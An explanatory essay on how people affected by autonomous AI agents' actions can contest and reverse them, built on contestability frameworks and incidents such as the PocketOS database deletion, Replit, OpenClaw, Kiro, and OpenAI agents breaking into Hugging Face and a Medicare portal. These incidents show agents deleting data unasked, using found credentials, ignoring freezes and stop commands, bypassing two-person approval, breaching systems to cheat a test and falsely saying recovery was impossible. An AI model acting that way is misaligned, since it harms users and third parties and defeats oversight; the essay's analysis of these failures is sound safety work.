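# Contesting and reversing the actions of autonomous AI agents

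## What it takes to contest an action, and how speed interferes

Two colleagues hold seats on the same flight under one booking. One of them asks an AI agent to move her to the evening departure. The agent cancels the whole booking and makes a new one for her alone, so her colleague loses his seat. He never used the agent, and nobody told him. Whether he gets the seat back depends on how soon he finds out, whether he can work out whom to complain to, and whether the airline has sold the seat by then. These factors affect the action's contestability, the degree to which people affected by an action can raise an objection with someone able to change the outcome, in time for the objection to matter.

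An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools (files, browsers, payment systems, messages) towards a goal, with people involved only at intervals. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts mistakes made by chatbots with those made by systems that have tools. A chatbot's mistake is usually a wrong sentence, which the reader can notice and ignore, but the same mistake by a system with tools changes something outside the conversation, and the change may last. Bad advice from a chatbot can also lose someone money, but only if a person acts on it. Much of what an agent does is harmless reading and searching, such as looking up flights. An action is consequential if it changes someone's money, data, legal position, access to a service or reputation, as cancelling a ticket does.

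The woman who wanted the later flight is the delegator, the person who gave the agent its task. The operator, perhaps her employer, is the organisation or person that runs the agent and sets its permissions. Her colleague is an affected party, someone who bears the effects of the action whether or not he used the agent. A reviewer, if one is available to him, can examine his objection and change the outcome. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), which includes a fellow passenger's cancelled travel among its examples, points out that the person who grants permission and the person who needs a remedy are often different people. Asking the delegator to approve the action does not help the colleague. He may also have no notice, meaning information that reaches him that the action happened and who is responsible for it, even if the operator has a complete technical log of the cancellation.

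### Contesting decisions and contesting actions

Most writing on contestability is about decisions, such as a bank refusing a loan, an agency cutting a benefit or a platform removing a post. European data-protection law gives people a right to contest some such decisions. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied what organisations and individuals think contestability requires. They read 116 published submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which had made contestability a principle in its own right, and analysed the 65 that mentioned appeal, redress or something similar. Respondents broadly agreed that contestability protects individuals against a more powerful decision maker, but disagreed about whether it is a value in itself or a means to fairness and accountability. Most had in mind the existing procedures for human decisions, in which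 a person complains to the organisation and then goes to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", a definition quoted in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023). Under this definition, people can contest a system while its makers are still designing it. Alfrink and colleagues list five system features and six development practices that would help, but *Contestable Camera Cars* says nobody has validated the framework.

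Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability narrowly, as providing information that gives a person a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They want to separate the question of whether one decision about one person was wrong from the question of whether anyone should deploy the system at all. They also distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice on what to change so that the next decision goes better. Their definition requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision.

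The narrow view seems more useful for agents, because the passenger wants to undo one past action and tips for next time don't help him. But the view has a gap. Even with the agent's full log, he might be unable to undo the action if the airline resold the seat an hour ago. Huang and Grote's definition leaves out time, which does little harm for a loan, because the refusal still stands next month and the bank can still change its mind.

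Notice also differs between the two cases. A loan applicant is waiting for an answer and generally gets one, although Lyons and colleagues cite findings that US states failed to tell people about automated decisions. The passenger had not applied for anything and so was not expecting an answer.

### From notice to remedy

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, breaks an idealised challenge into six steps:

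1. Harm discovery: a person learns that a system has produced a harmful decision.
2. System explanation: she may ask why it did so.
3. Challenge consideration: she weighs whether to challenge it.
4. Challenge argument: she argues for a change.
5. AI system argument: the system may respond with a justification.
6. Resolution: someone adjudicates, and the decision stands or something changes.

His worked example is a bank's loan system. A bank's customer knows whom to argue with, which is presumably why his list has no separate step for finding out who is responsible. Contesting an agent's action requires that step, right after the affected person learns of the action. The steps are then to learn of the action, find the responsible party, understand what happened, object, have the objection reviewed and get a remedy.

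The difficulties begin with notice. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides the path into its own four steps and places two obstacles at the start. People often don't know that an AI system was involved, and they recognise the harm late.

Suppose the passenger does find out. The airline's records show a valid cancellation from a valid account. Responsibility might lie with his colleague, her employer, the company that sells the agent or the company that trained the model. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Courts address that question slowly and after the fact, if at all. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own architecture, built around a registry of agents, so they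 have a reason to make the gap look large. Their technical point still seems sound, because a login credential doesn't identify the person who must answer for its use. Shi and DiFranzo suggest, more modestly, that each action should carry an identifier that an outsider can quote without needing to see the agent's console or the original prompt.

Next, the passenger has to understand what happened. Diakopoulos distinguishes an explanation, which covers the facts and process behind a decision, from a justification, which is the norm that makes the decision acceptable. In the loan case, the explanation is that the applicant's debt was too high relative to her income, and the justification is that the bank's responsible-lending policy rules out loans above that threshold. She can dispute the figure's accuracy or argue that a fair-lending norm outweighs the policy. For the passenger, the explanation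 might be that both seats were under one booking reference. The justification, which he will want to contest, would have to be that whoever makes a booking may cancel all of it.

According to *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020), someone reviewing a contested action has to establish whether the system followed the relevant rules in that case, and even a good explanation doesn't settle this. The reviewer needs a record of the inputs, the state of the world at the time and, if the software learns as it runs, which version was running.

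To contest an action, people need a channel for objecting and a reviewer with the authority to change something. An operator may provide neither. Drawing on research into dozens of real disputes, Diakopoulos lists what operators do instead: they deny or deflect responsibility, play down the harm, restrict the channels, blame human staff, withhold information, or make tactical concessions and delay. Delay is the main concern with agents. In a loan dispute, it mostly means a longer wait for the applicant. But if an agent's action becomes permanent after a certain date, an operator can keep it in place by stalling past that date, without ever answering the objection.

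### Stopping, reversing and compensating

Stopping an action means interrupting it before it is complete, reversing it means restoring the state before the action, and compensating means paying for a loss that remains. The airline has all three options, which the man would not regard as equivalent. It could stop the cancellation by holding it until both passengers confirm, reverse it by putting him back in his seat, or compensate him with a refund after the plane has left.

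Stopping an agent usually relies on a checkpoint, where the agent must wait for approval before it acts, or on someone who is watching and can interrupt it. The affected party almost never controls either of these, which belong to the delegator or the operator. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that kill switches and rollbacks may not always work, because agents can run at superhuman speed and scale and take irreversible actions.

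How much an operator can reverse depends on the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changed | Reading a database |
| R1, restorable | A saved copy of the earlier state, which the agent's side can write back before outsiders see the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
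| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table and then removing it |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing someone's access rights |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Sending private content to outsiders |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only under three conditions. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever restores it must be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because people who have read a message still remember it after it is deleted.

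Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. One of them, also with AI assistance, then rated 148 of the tools again and matched the draft on only 75, mostly because the new ratings were more pessimistic. The exact share is therefore unreliable, and it is a share of tools rather than actions. It is still a reason not to assume that an agent's action can be undone.

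Reversing an agent's action can destroy later work. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, someone else later edited a different paragraph, and the experimenters then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This brought back the original text but erased the later edit in all four versions of the file. A more careful method, which removed only the agent's edit, kept the later work. When both edits fell on the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The files were small and synthetic, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. It does mean that a reversal can do more damage the longer a dispute lasts, even if the backup is safe.

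### Whether there is enough time

The worry about time predates AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines might in theory stay open to human criticism, but that the criticism could come too late to be relevant. People and machines work on different time scales, and a driver who reacts slowly may hit the wall before he brakes. Wiener was at least as concerned about missing information as about missing control, because people may not know they need to act even when acting would change the machine's course. He warned about machinery whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it finishes. He advised being quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one people really want.

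In one of his examples, the harm develops slowly. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner at least knew he had a factory, while someone affected by an AI agent's action may not know that an agent is involved.

For approval before an action, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers a simple measure, the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs for a review. When the window is shorter than the review, nobody can approve each action individually. A similar comparison works for challenges after the action. The reversal period is the time after an action during which reversal is still possible. A challenge can reverse the action only if

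*time to notice + time to locate the responsible party + time to object + time to decide ≤ reversal period.*

Timing starts when the agent acts. Time spent understanding what happened counts towards objecting, and time spent carrying out the decision counts towards deciding. Pi and Proctor note that the steps often overlap in practice, in which case the sum should include only the time each step adds.

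Suppose an agent tidying a housing association's shared drive takes nine seconds to delete a roofer's folder of survey photographs. The storage company keeps a backup for 30 days. The roofer finds the folder missing on day 6, needs 2 days to learn whose agent deleted it, spends 1 day on an objection and waits 10 days for a decision. She gets her photographs back on day 19, with 11 days to spare. Nobody could have stopped the deletion, but it was still contestable. If she hadn't opened the drive until day 20, the decision would have come on day 33, after the backup had expired, even though the agent and the reviewer had taken the same time as before.

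*Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". This is true, but the roofer bore part of that cost, since she spent days dealing with someone else's mistake.

Another hypothetical agent works slowly. It goes through the association's list of suppliers at one a day and moves some of them down the ranking for future invitations to bid. Anyone who knew about it would have weeks to step in, and the old rankings stay on file for 90 days. But nobody tells the suppliers. The roofer notices only when she does her accounts ten months later, which is more than three times the 90-day period for reversing the change.

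The condition therefore doesn't include the action's duration. Duration matters for stopping an action, because someone has to notice and intervene before it ends. A nine-second action leaves no time for that, so any correction has to come from reversal. Speed also lets an agent take many further steps before anyone notices the first, and *Designing for Doubt* points out that an early irreversible step limits the corrections available for everything after it. If the deletion in the roofer's case had automatically sent her clients a message that her survey was void, restoring a backup would not have recalled the message.

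Even when the condition is met, a reviewer can still be wrong or powerless. An operator can also make the condition much easier to meet. If an objection preserved the backup until the decision, the time to decide would no longer count toward the total, and the roofer would only have to object by day 30.

### Whether there are enough reviewers

The ten days that the roofer waited assume that someone was free to look at her case. Whether that holds depends on volume:

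*daily growth of the backlog = (actions per day × share contested) − reviews per day.*

Suppose an operator's agents perform 10,000 consequential actions a day and people contest 2% of them. Staff can review only 150 of the 200 daily objections, so the backlog grows by 50 cases a day. After 30 days the backlog is 1,500 cases, and a new one waits 10 days for review. The wait grows by a day every three days. If the roofer's objection joined this queue after day 33, it would wait longer than the 11 days she had to spare, and she would lose her photographs even if nothing else in her case changed.

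If the agent's actions double to 20,000 a day, with the same staff and the same share contested, the backlog grows by 250 cases a day, five times as fast as before. An operator can often double an agent's activity by paying for more computing, but doubling the number of competent reviewers means hiring and training more people.

Some of the Australian respondents worried about this for ordinary automated decisions. One group asked whether "a flurry of objections" would clog decision-making and delay redress until it caused hardship. Others listed fatigue, complacency, bias and the difficulty of scaling among the problems of human review. Fatigue can make review look more efficient than it is, because a tired reviewer who approves everything in a minute without examining it completes more reviews per day and shortens the queue. Handing the reviews to another AI system would also increase the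 number completed, but Diakopoulos thinks AI systems can't and shouldn't judge these disputes themselves, because those disputes depend on norms as well as facts.

Aler Tubella and colleagues consider checking every decision against the rules as it is made, which would catch errors before anyone had to object. They expect this to slow the system considerably and cost a lot, and suggest that an organisation may prefer to check only contested decisions and accept the sanctions when it has broken a rule. That is reasonable where a sanction makes up for the breach. When an action can be reversed only for a short time, however, it amounts to deciding in advance to compensate people rather than reverse the action.

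The volume condition can also be misleading, because the share of actions that people contest depends on how many people are notified. If affected parties never hear of an action, hardly anyone objects, the queue stays empty, and the operator can truthfully report almost no complaints. The slow agent with the supplier list would have no complaints on record for ten months.

### Misuse and robustness failure

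People disagree about whether lost contestability should be a category of AI risk alongside the better-known categories of misuse and robustness failure. Misuse is harm caused by a person using an AI system with harmful intent, as when a thief tells an agent to empty someone else's bank account. Robustness failure is harm caused by a system departing from its intended behaviour when given unfamiliar, faulty or hostile inputs. For example, an agent might follow instructions hidden in a web page and forward its user's private files.

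## A company database deleted in nine seconds

By that definition, the deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 was a robustness failure. An AI agent responded to a login that didn't work by deleting a storage disk that nobody had asked it to touch. What happened to the company and its customers over the next two days depended less on the agent than on how the hosting company had built its delete command and how long it took to reach someone who could get the data back.

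PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, which runs databases and servers for other businesses. Most of the public information comes from two interested parties. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a day after the deletion, before he had his data back. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway a few days later, and his post also promotes Railway's products for AI agents. They agree on what the agent did but disagree about some of the safeguards.

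### What the agent did

PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool whose agent can write and run commands, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to Friday 24 April. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a storage disk that holds a database.

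To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password when it sends commands to a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and according to Crane nobody there knew that it could do anything else. The agent sent Railway a single request with the token, the delete command and the identifier of a volume. That volume held the production database, the live database of customers' bookings. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which were stored on the same volume.

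Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. The reply, which he calls a confession, is mostly a list of safety rules the agent had broken, along with an admission that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weaker evidence than the testimony Crane takes it to be, because a language model asked about an earlier action writes a plausible explanation that may not match what produced the action. The only operating rule in the reply that covers destructive commands is about git, a program for tracking versions of code. A careful engineer would apply the same caution to a database, but the quoted rule doesn't mention databases.

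### Two days for three parties

Within ten minutes, Crane had written publicly on X to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway's staff still could not tell Crane whether they could recover anything. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could access, which was three months old.

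By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Every reservation from the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing firms that had signed up recently, although their accounts no longer existed in PocketOS's restored database. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out.

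On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Cooper both said the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Tom's Hardware said the data was restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back.

| Party | When it learned of the deletion | Whom it could ask | What it could restore |
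|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Friday, within ten minutes | Railway | At first a three-month-old copy; on Sunday, with Railway's help, the deleted database |
| Railway | Friday, from Crane's messages | Its own engineers | The whole database, from copies that Crane could not see |
| Rental firms | By Saturday morning, as renters arrived | PocketOS | Whatever bookings they could piece together from other records, until Sunday |

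Crane noticed the deletion, found Railway and objected within minutes, then spent nearly all the remaining time waiting for an answer. The reversal period was long enough, but he had no way of knowing how long it was or whether there was one, so he had to start rebuilding without knowing if he needed to. Rebuilding could also have created more work later, since any bookings that firms typed into the old copy on Saturday would be missing from Friday's database, and someone would have to merge the two.

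It is less clear why half an hour's work took so long to begin. Abdelwahab writes that deleting the volume through the API made its backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, which may have misled Railway's support staff as well as Crane. Crane later said that Cooper stepped in the moment he found out, but this seems to conflict with Crane's first post, which quotes Cooper's reply to the original complaint. Perhaps Cooper saw the complaint early and learned only on Sunday that his staff had made no progress on it.

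The rental firms had less recourse than Crane did. They had not chosen Cursor or Railway and may never have heard of either. They could complain only to PocketOS, which was itself waiting for an answer. Sunday's recovery did not help anyone who had been at a rental counter on Saturday. Reversing the deletion could have helped with those bookings only before the counters opened, and after that the only remedy left was compensation.

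### Why a warning would not have helped

Even if Crane had received an alert the instant the agent sent its request, he could not have stopped the deletion. He would have had nine seconds to read the alert and realise that the volume was the live one, and Railway gave him no way to intervene. Abdelwahab confirms that, until that week, a deletion through the API ran immediately and customers could not undo it. Earlier decisions by people at both companies had left Crane in that position.

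Crane writes that every Railway token carries full power over the account, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the easiest route through the setup page produced the broadest kind. Both may be partly right, because Railway's limits restrict where a token works but, as Abdelwahab describes them, not what it can do there. If PocketOS was managing domains for its live system, a token limited to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production database. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and in Abdelwahab's list, only the sign-in method for outside apps has permissions that specific.

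Railway stored the backups that customers could see on the same volume as the data, and Crane quotes a warning in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Those backups can undo a bad edit but not the deletion of the volume itself. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. The data presumably came back from those, although Abdelwahab doesn't quite say so. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the deletion looked irreversible on Friday but turned out on Sunday to be only hard to recover, because PocketOS could not get the data back until Railway's staff helped.

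Third, there was no checkpoint between accepting the agent's request and carrying out the deletion. Cursor advertises guardrails that can block destructive commands and advises requiring human approval for privileged operations, but neither prevented this request. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the services receiving an agent's commands must enforce the limits. He wants them to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply for itself, such as a reply to a text message. That seems right for rare actions such as deleting a production database, but it would work less well for frequent ones because reviewers get tired.

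Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. With the same delay in the API, Crane could have missed every alert on Friday afternoon, found the problem on Saturday morning and still undone the deletion himself, however fast the command ran. Railway has since added the delay to deletions made through the API and to the deletion of backups.

### Replit, Antigravity, OpenClaw and Kiro

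Other agents have done similar damage, with different obstacles to reversing it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools write software from plain-language requests. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, losing 1,206 records about executives (Huang, 2026, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*). When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent said a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone.

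The answer was false. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may refer to the same recovery. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, already described rollback as covering database changes. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesman attributes the false answer to hallucination, in which a model generates false statements, and says that Replit now makes the agent search the documentation before answering. Replit also separated its customers' development databases from their live ones.

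Crane had to wait for a company to answer him. Lemkin asked the system that had caused the damage whether anyone could repair it, which was natural because nobody else was in the conversation. It answered immediately but incorrectly, and if he had believed it, he would have given up while his data was still there. This is a second reason to be careful with the PocketOS agent's confession. An agent's fluent account of what went wrong, or of what is still possible, needs checking against the logs and the documentation.

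*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, describes a user who wanted Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to clear one project's cache, the temporary files that a program can create again. The agent ran a command that deleted an entire partition of the user's drive and bypassed the recycle bin. The user needed nobody's permission to restore the files, but attempts to recover them largely failed, and no hosting company had a forgotten copy.

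Unlike in those two deletions, the user had a chance to step in partway through an incident with OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email. A director at Meta who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved. Huang writes that the agent's memory system dropped the instruction to wait for approval. The agent began deleting her inbox while she watched. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to get to her computer and shut the process down by hand. By then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

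She knew in time and had the authority to stop the agent, but she still lost emails for a while. Her stop command reached the agent the same way as any other message, so it worked only if the agent acted on it. Shutting down the process didn't require the agent to cooperate, but she could do it only from her computer, so the number of emails she lost depended on how long she took to get there.

A service interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, affected people with no connection to the agent. In December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro make changes to a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Palyekar and Sultan, reporting for Reuters on a Financial Times story, write that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of two regions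 in mainland China. Wang and colleagues add that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems.

Amazon rejects much of this. It attributes the interruption to user error in setting up access, calls the event extremely limited, and says it received no customer inquiries. GeekWire notes that the Financial Times counted at least two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim of a second one entirely false. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the company objects even to the word "outage". The lack of inquiries may mean the fault was minor, or that customers saw a page wouldn't load and waited, unaware that an agent was involved. Still, people who can't view their spending for half a day mostly want the page back, and they got it. The Kiro incident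 is good evidence that an agent's mistakes can affect people outside the company, but it gives little reason to think those people lost anything they needed to contest.

### Whether these were ordinary software accidents

Amazon argues that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. Another Railway customer's deletion provides a nearly controlled comparison for PocketOS. On 13 April, eleven days before the Cursor agent's deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had two conflicting volumes and deleted the wrong one with the same API command. The message doesn't mention an agent. The deleted volume held live data, and antjanlaban asked whether any copy survived, even a low-level snapshot.

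A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made on the website, where Railway queues the deletion and emails the customer a link to restore the volume. The thread doesn't mention a recovery, and Railway's forum software later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted again. The employee had also replied in another thread, where there may have been further developments.

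This strongly supports the objection. A person and an agent sent the same command, and in both cases the lack of a delay made the loss appear permanent. It is also unclear why a Railway employee called antjanlaban's loss permanent if the company keeps disaster backups for everyone. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while antjanlaban's got one reply. That doesn't prove that publicity led to the recovery of Crane's data, but the possibility is hard to rule out.

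A later customer lost its bookings and financial records through a command run inside its database. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, its representative asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. The reply was that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume but not commands run within a database. Because this limit, again, didn't depend on who or what gave the command, PocketOS would presumably have received the same answer if the Cursor agent had emptied the database that way and left the volume in place.

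The user antjanlaban meant to delete a volume but chose the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS meant to delete anything. Abdelwahab argues that a person running a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of a task, which can drift. He also says that people know staging from production and agents often don't, which is less convincing because antjanlaban, a Railway customer, had just picked the wrong volume. He adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while agents tend to keep going. He gives no figures for this, though antjanlaban did stop, and could tell Railway the exact volume and the approximate time of the deletion.

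The stray token is a clearer difference. After the incident, a customer called sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* what Railway would change, and someone replied that anyone who keeps production keys out of random files should be fine. The advice is reasonable and old, but the usual worry about a key in a forgotten file is that an intruder will find it. An engineer fixing a login problem in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for another key and try it on a delete command. The agent did, so a permission that had been harmless because nobody thought of using it became dangerous.

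An ordinary script can also delete a database in seconds with nobody watching, but someone can read the script before it runs. A PwC consultant interviewed by IT Brew recommends scripts over agents for critical jobs such as updating a database, because a script follows known steps with specified credentials and can save a file describing how to undo them. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody at PocketOS could have read the delete command before the agent wrote it. "Every tool we've built is for a human in the loop," Crane told Leib. Railway's API had no confirmation step because its callers were deploy scripts and engineers, so someone had supposedly thought the command through already.

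The objection holds almost completely for the rental firms. If an engineer had deleted the volume by mistake on Friday afternoon, the firms would have been missing the same bookings on Saturday and would have had the same company to complain to. Agents could leave the firms worse off by making such deletions more frequent, but a few publicised accidents aren't enough to establish whether that is happening.

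## Agents inside other people's systems: Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal

The rental firms had chosen PocketOS, but Hugging Face and Services Australia had no such connection to the agents that entered their systems in June and July 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agents in internal tests. OpenAI says it never intended either intrusion, and it hasn't tried to justify them, so neither organisation had to argue that the agents had done wrong. But both had to find out that an intrusion had happened and whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself within days, while Services Australia learned that agents had entered its systems from an email almost three months later.

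### A weekend in July

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents searched for the answers to the test and identified Hugging Face as a likely place to find them. According to the chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July and had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers) by Sunday. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

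Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection of the attack only to "earlier this week". OpenAI's monitoring raised its first alert on 19 July. Its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports, from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that it already had, and only then realised that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion.

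The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face's log of the attacker's actions had more than 17,000 entries. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. It provides an outside check on the attack, but it stops before most of the period in which OpenAI and Hugging Face were finding out what had happened, so the account of what OpenAI knew and when comes mainly from OpenAI.

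### Defending without a name

Hugging Face could stop the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the route in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials, so that they no longer worked for anyone who held them. To work out what the agents had touched, Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over the log, which the company says took hours instead of the usual days.

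Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for that analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. An affected organisation without the staff or hardware to do the same would have had to read the logs more slowly or wait for an outside specialist.

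Hugging Face could not contest the intrusion directly until OpenAI came forward, because it had nobody to ask to halt the agents, hand over their records or delete what they had copied. It reported the attack to law enforcement and said publicly that it did not know which model the agents ran on. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an autonomous attacker with no known owner. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. By then Hugging Face had protected its own systems, but it could not protect anyone else's.

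Once the two companies were in contact, Hugging Face learned that the agents had been looking for a way to cheat on a test, which even good defences could not have revealed. This helps in judging what might happen to the stolen data, since a criminal would have had other uses for it. OpenAI (2026) also reports taking steps that only the operator could take, namely deactivating and encrypting the research model and contributing to Hugging Face's own review of the incident.

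OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how serious the problem was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face could not have known about any of them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails the company uses on released products, which it had left off for the test, would have detected the activity as unsafe.

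Other affected parties had less information about what had happened. The agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. They also used four accounts on four other services, including a data storage service. On 28 July, OpenAI promised to notify the owners of those services directly. That wording leaves it to each service to tell the account holder. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had reached partners' or customers' data, and it promised to contact anyone affected as required. In the meantime, it advised its users to replace their access tokens and review their recent activity. The advice was sensible, but many people had to do a little work because nobody could yet say which of them needed to.

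### Eighty-four days before anyone wrote to Services Australia

The Medicare intrusion came first, on 18 June, but took much longer to become public. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a Services Australia portal that publishes Medicare statistics and opened files there that were not meant for the public.

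The most detailed chronology is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 11 August as the day OpenAI found the activity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), relaying the Guardian, gives 22 September as the day Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details. Together these dates divide the time up to the parliamentary hearing as follows:

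| Period | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 | Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 | OpenAI knew and had not told the agency |
| 10 to 22 September | 12 | The agency had OpenAI's email but had not contacted the company |
| 22 September to 6 October | 14 | The two were in contact, and the prime minister made the incident public |

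The first two rows add up to the 84 days that most reports give for OpenAI's delay. That count uses the American date for the intrusion and the Australian date for the email. In Australian time, the agent acted early on 19 June and the email arrived just under 83 days later.

The longest gap is also the hardest to blame on slow correspondence. OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face affair had led it to search back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia's systems had not detected the intrusion, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber security agency, published a notice about OpenAI's agents and Hugging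 Face. One of those agents had been inside an Australian government portal 36 days earlier, but the directorate did not hear of it until 53 days after publishing the notice.

OpenAI's email, when it came, gave fairly good notice of what had happened. The company wrote that one of its models had got into the portal, described what the model had read and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But it sent the email at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it about 35 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. After the weekend they began checking whether the weakness was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

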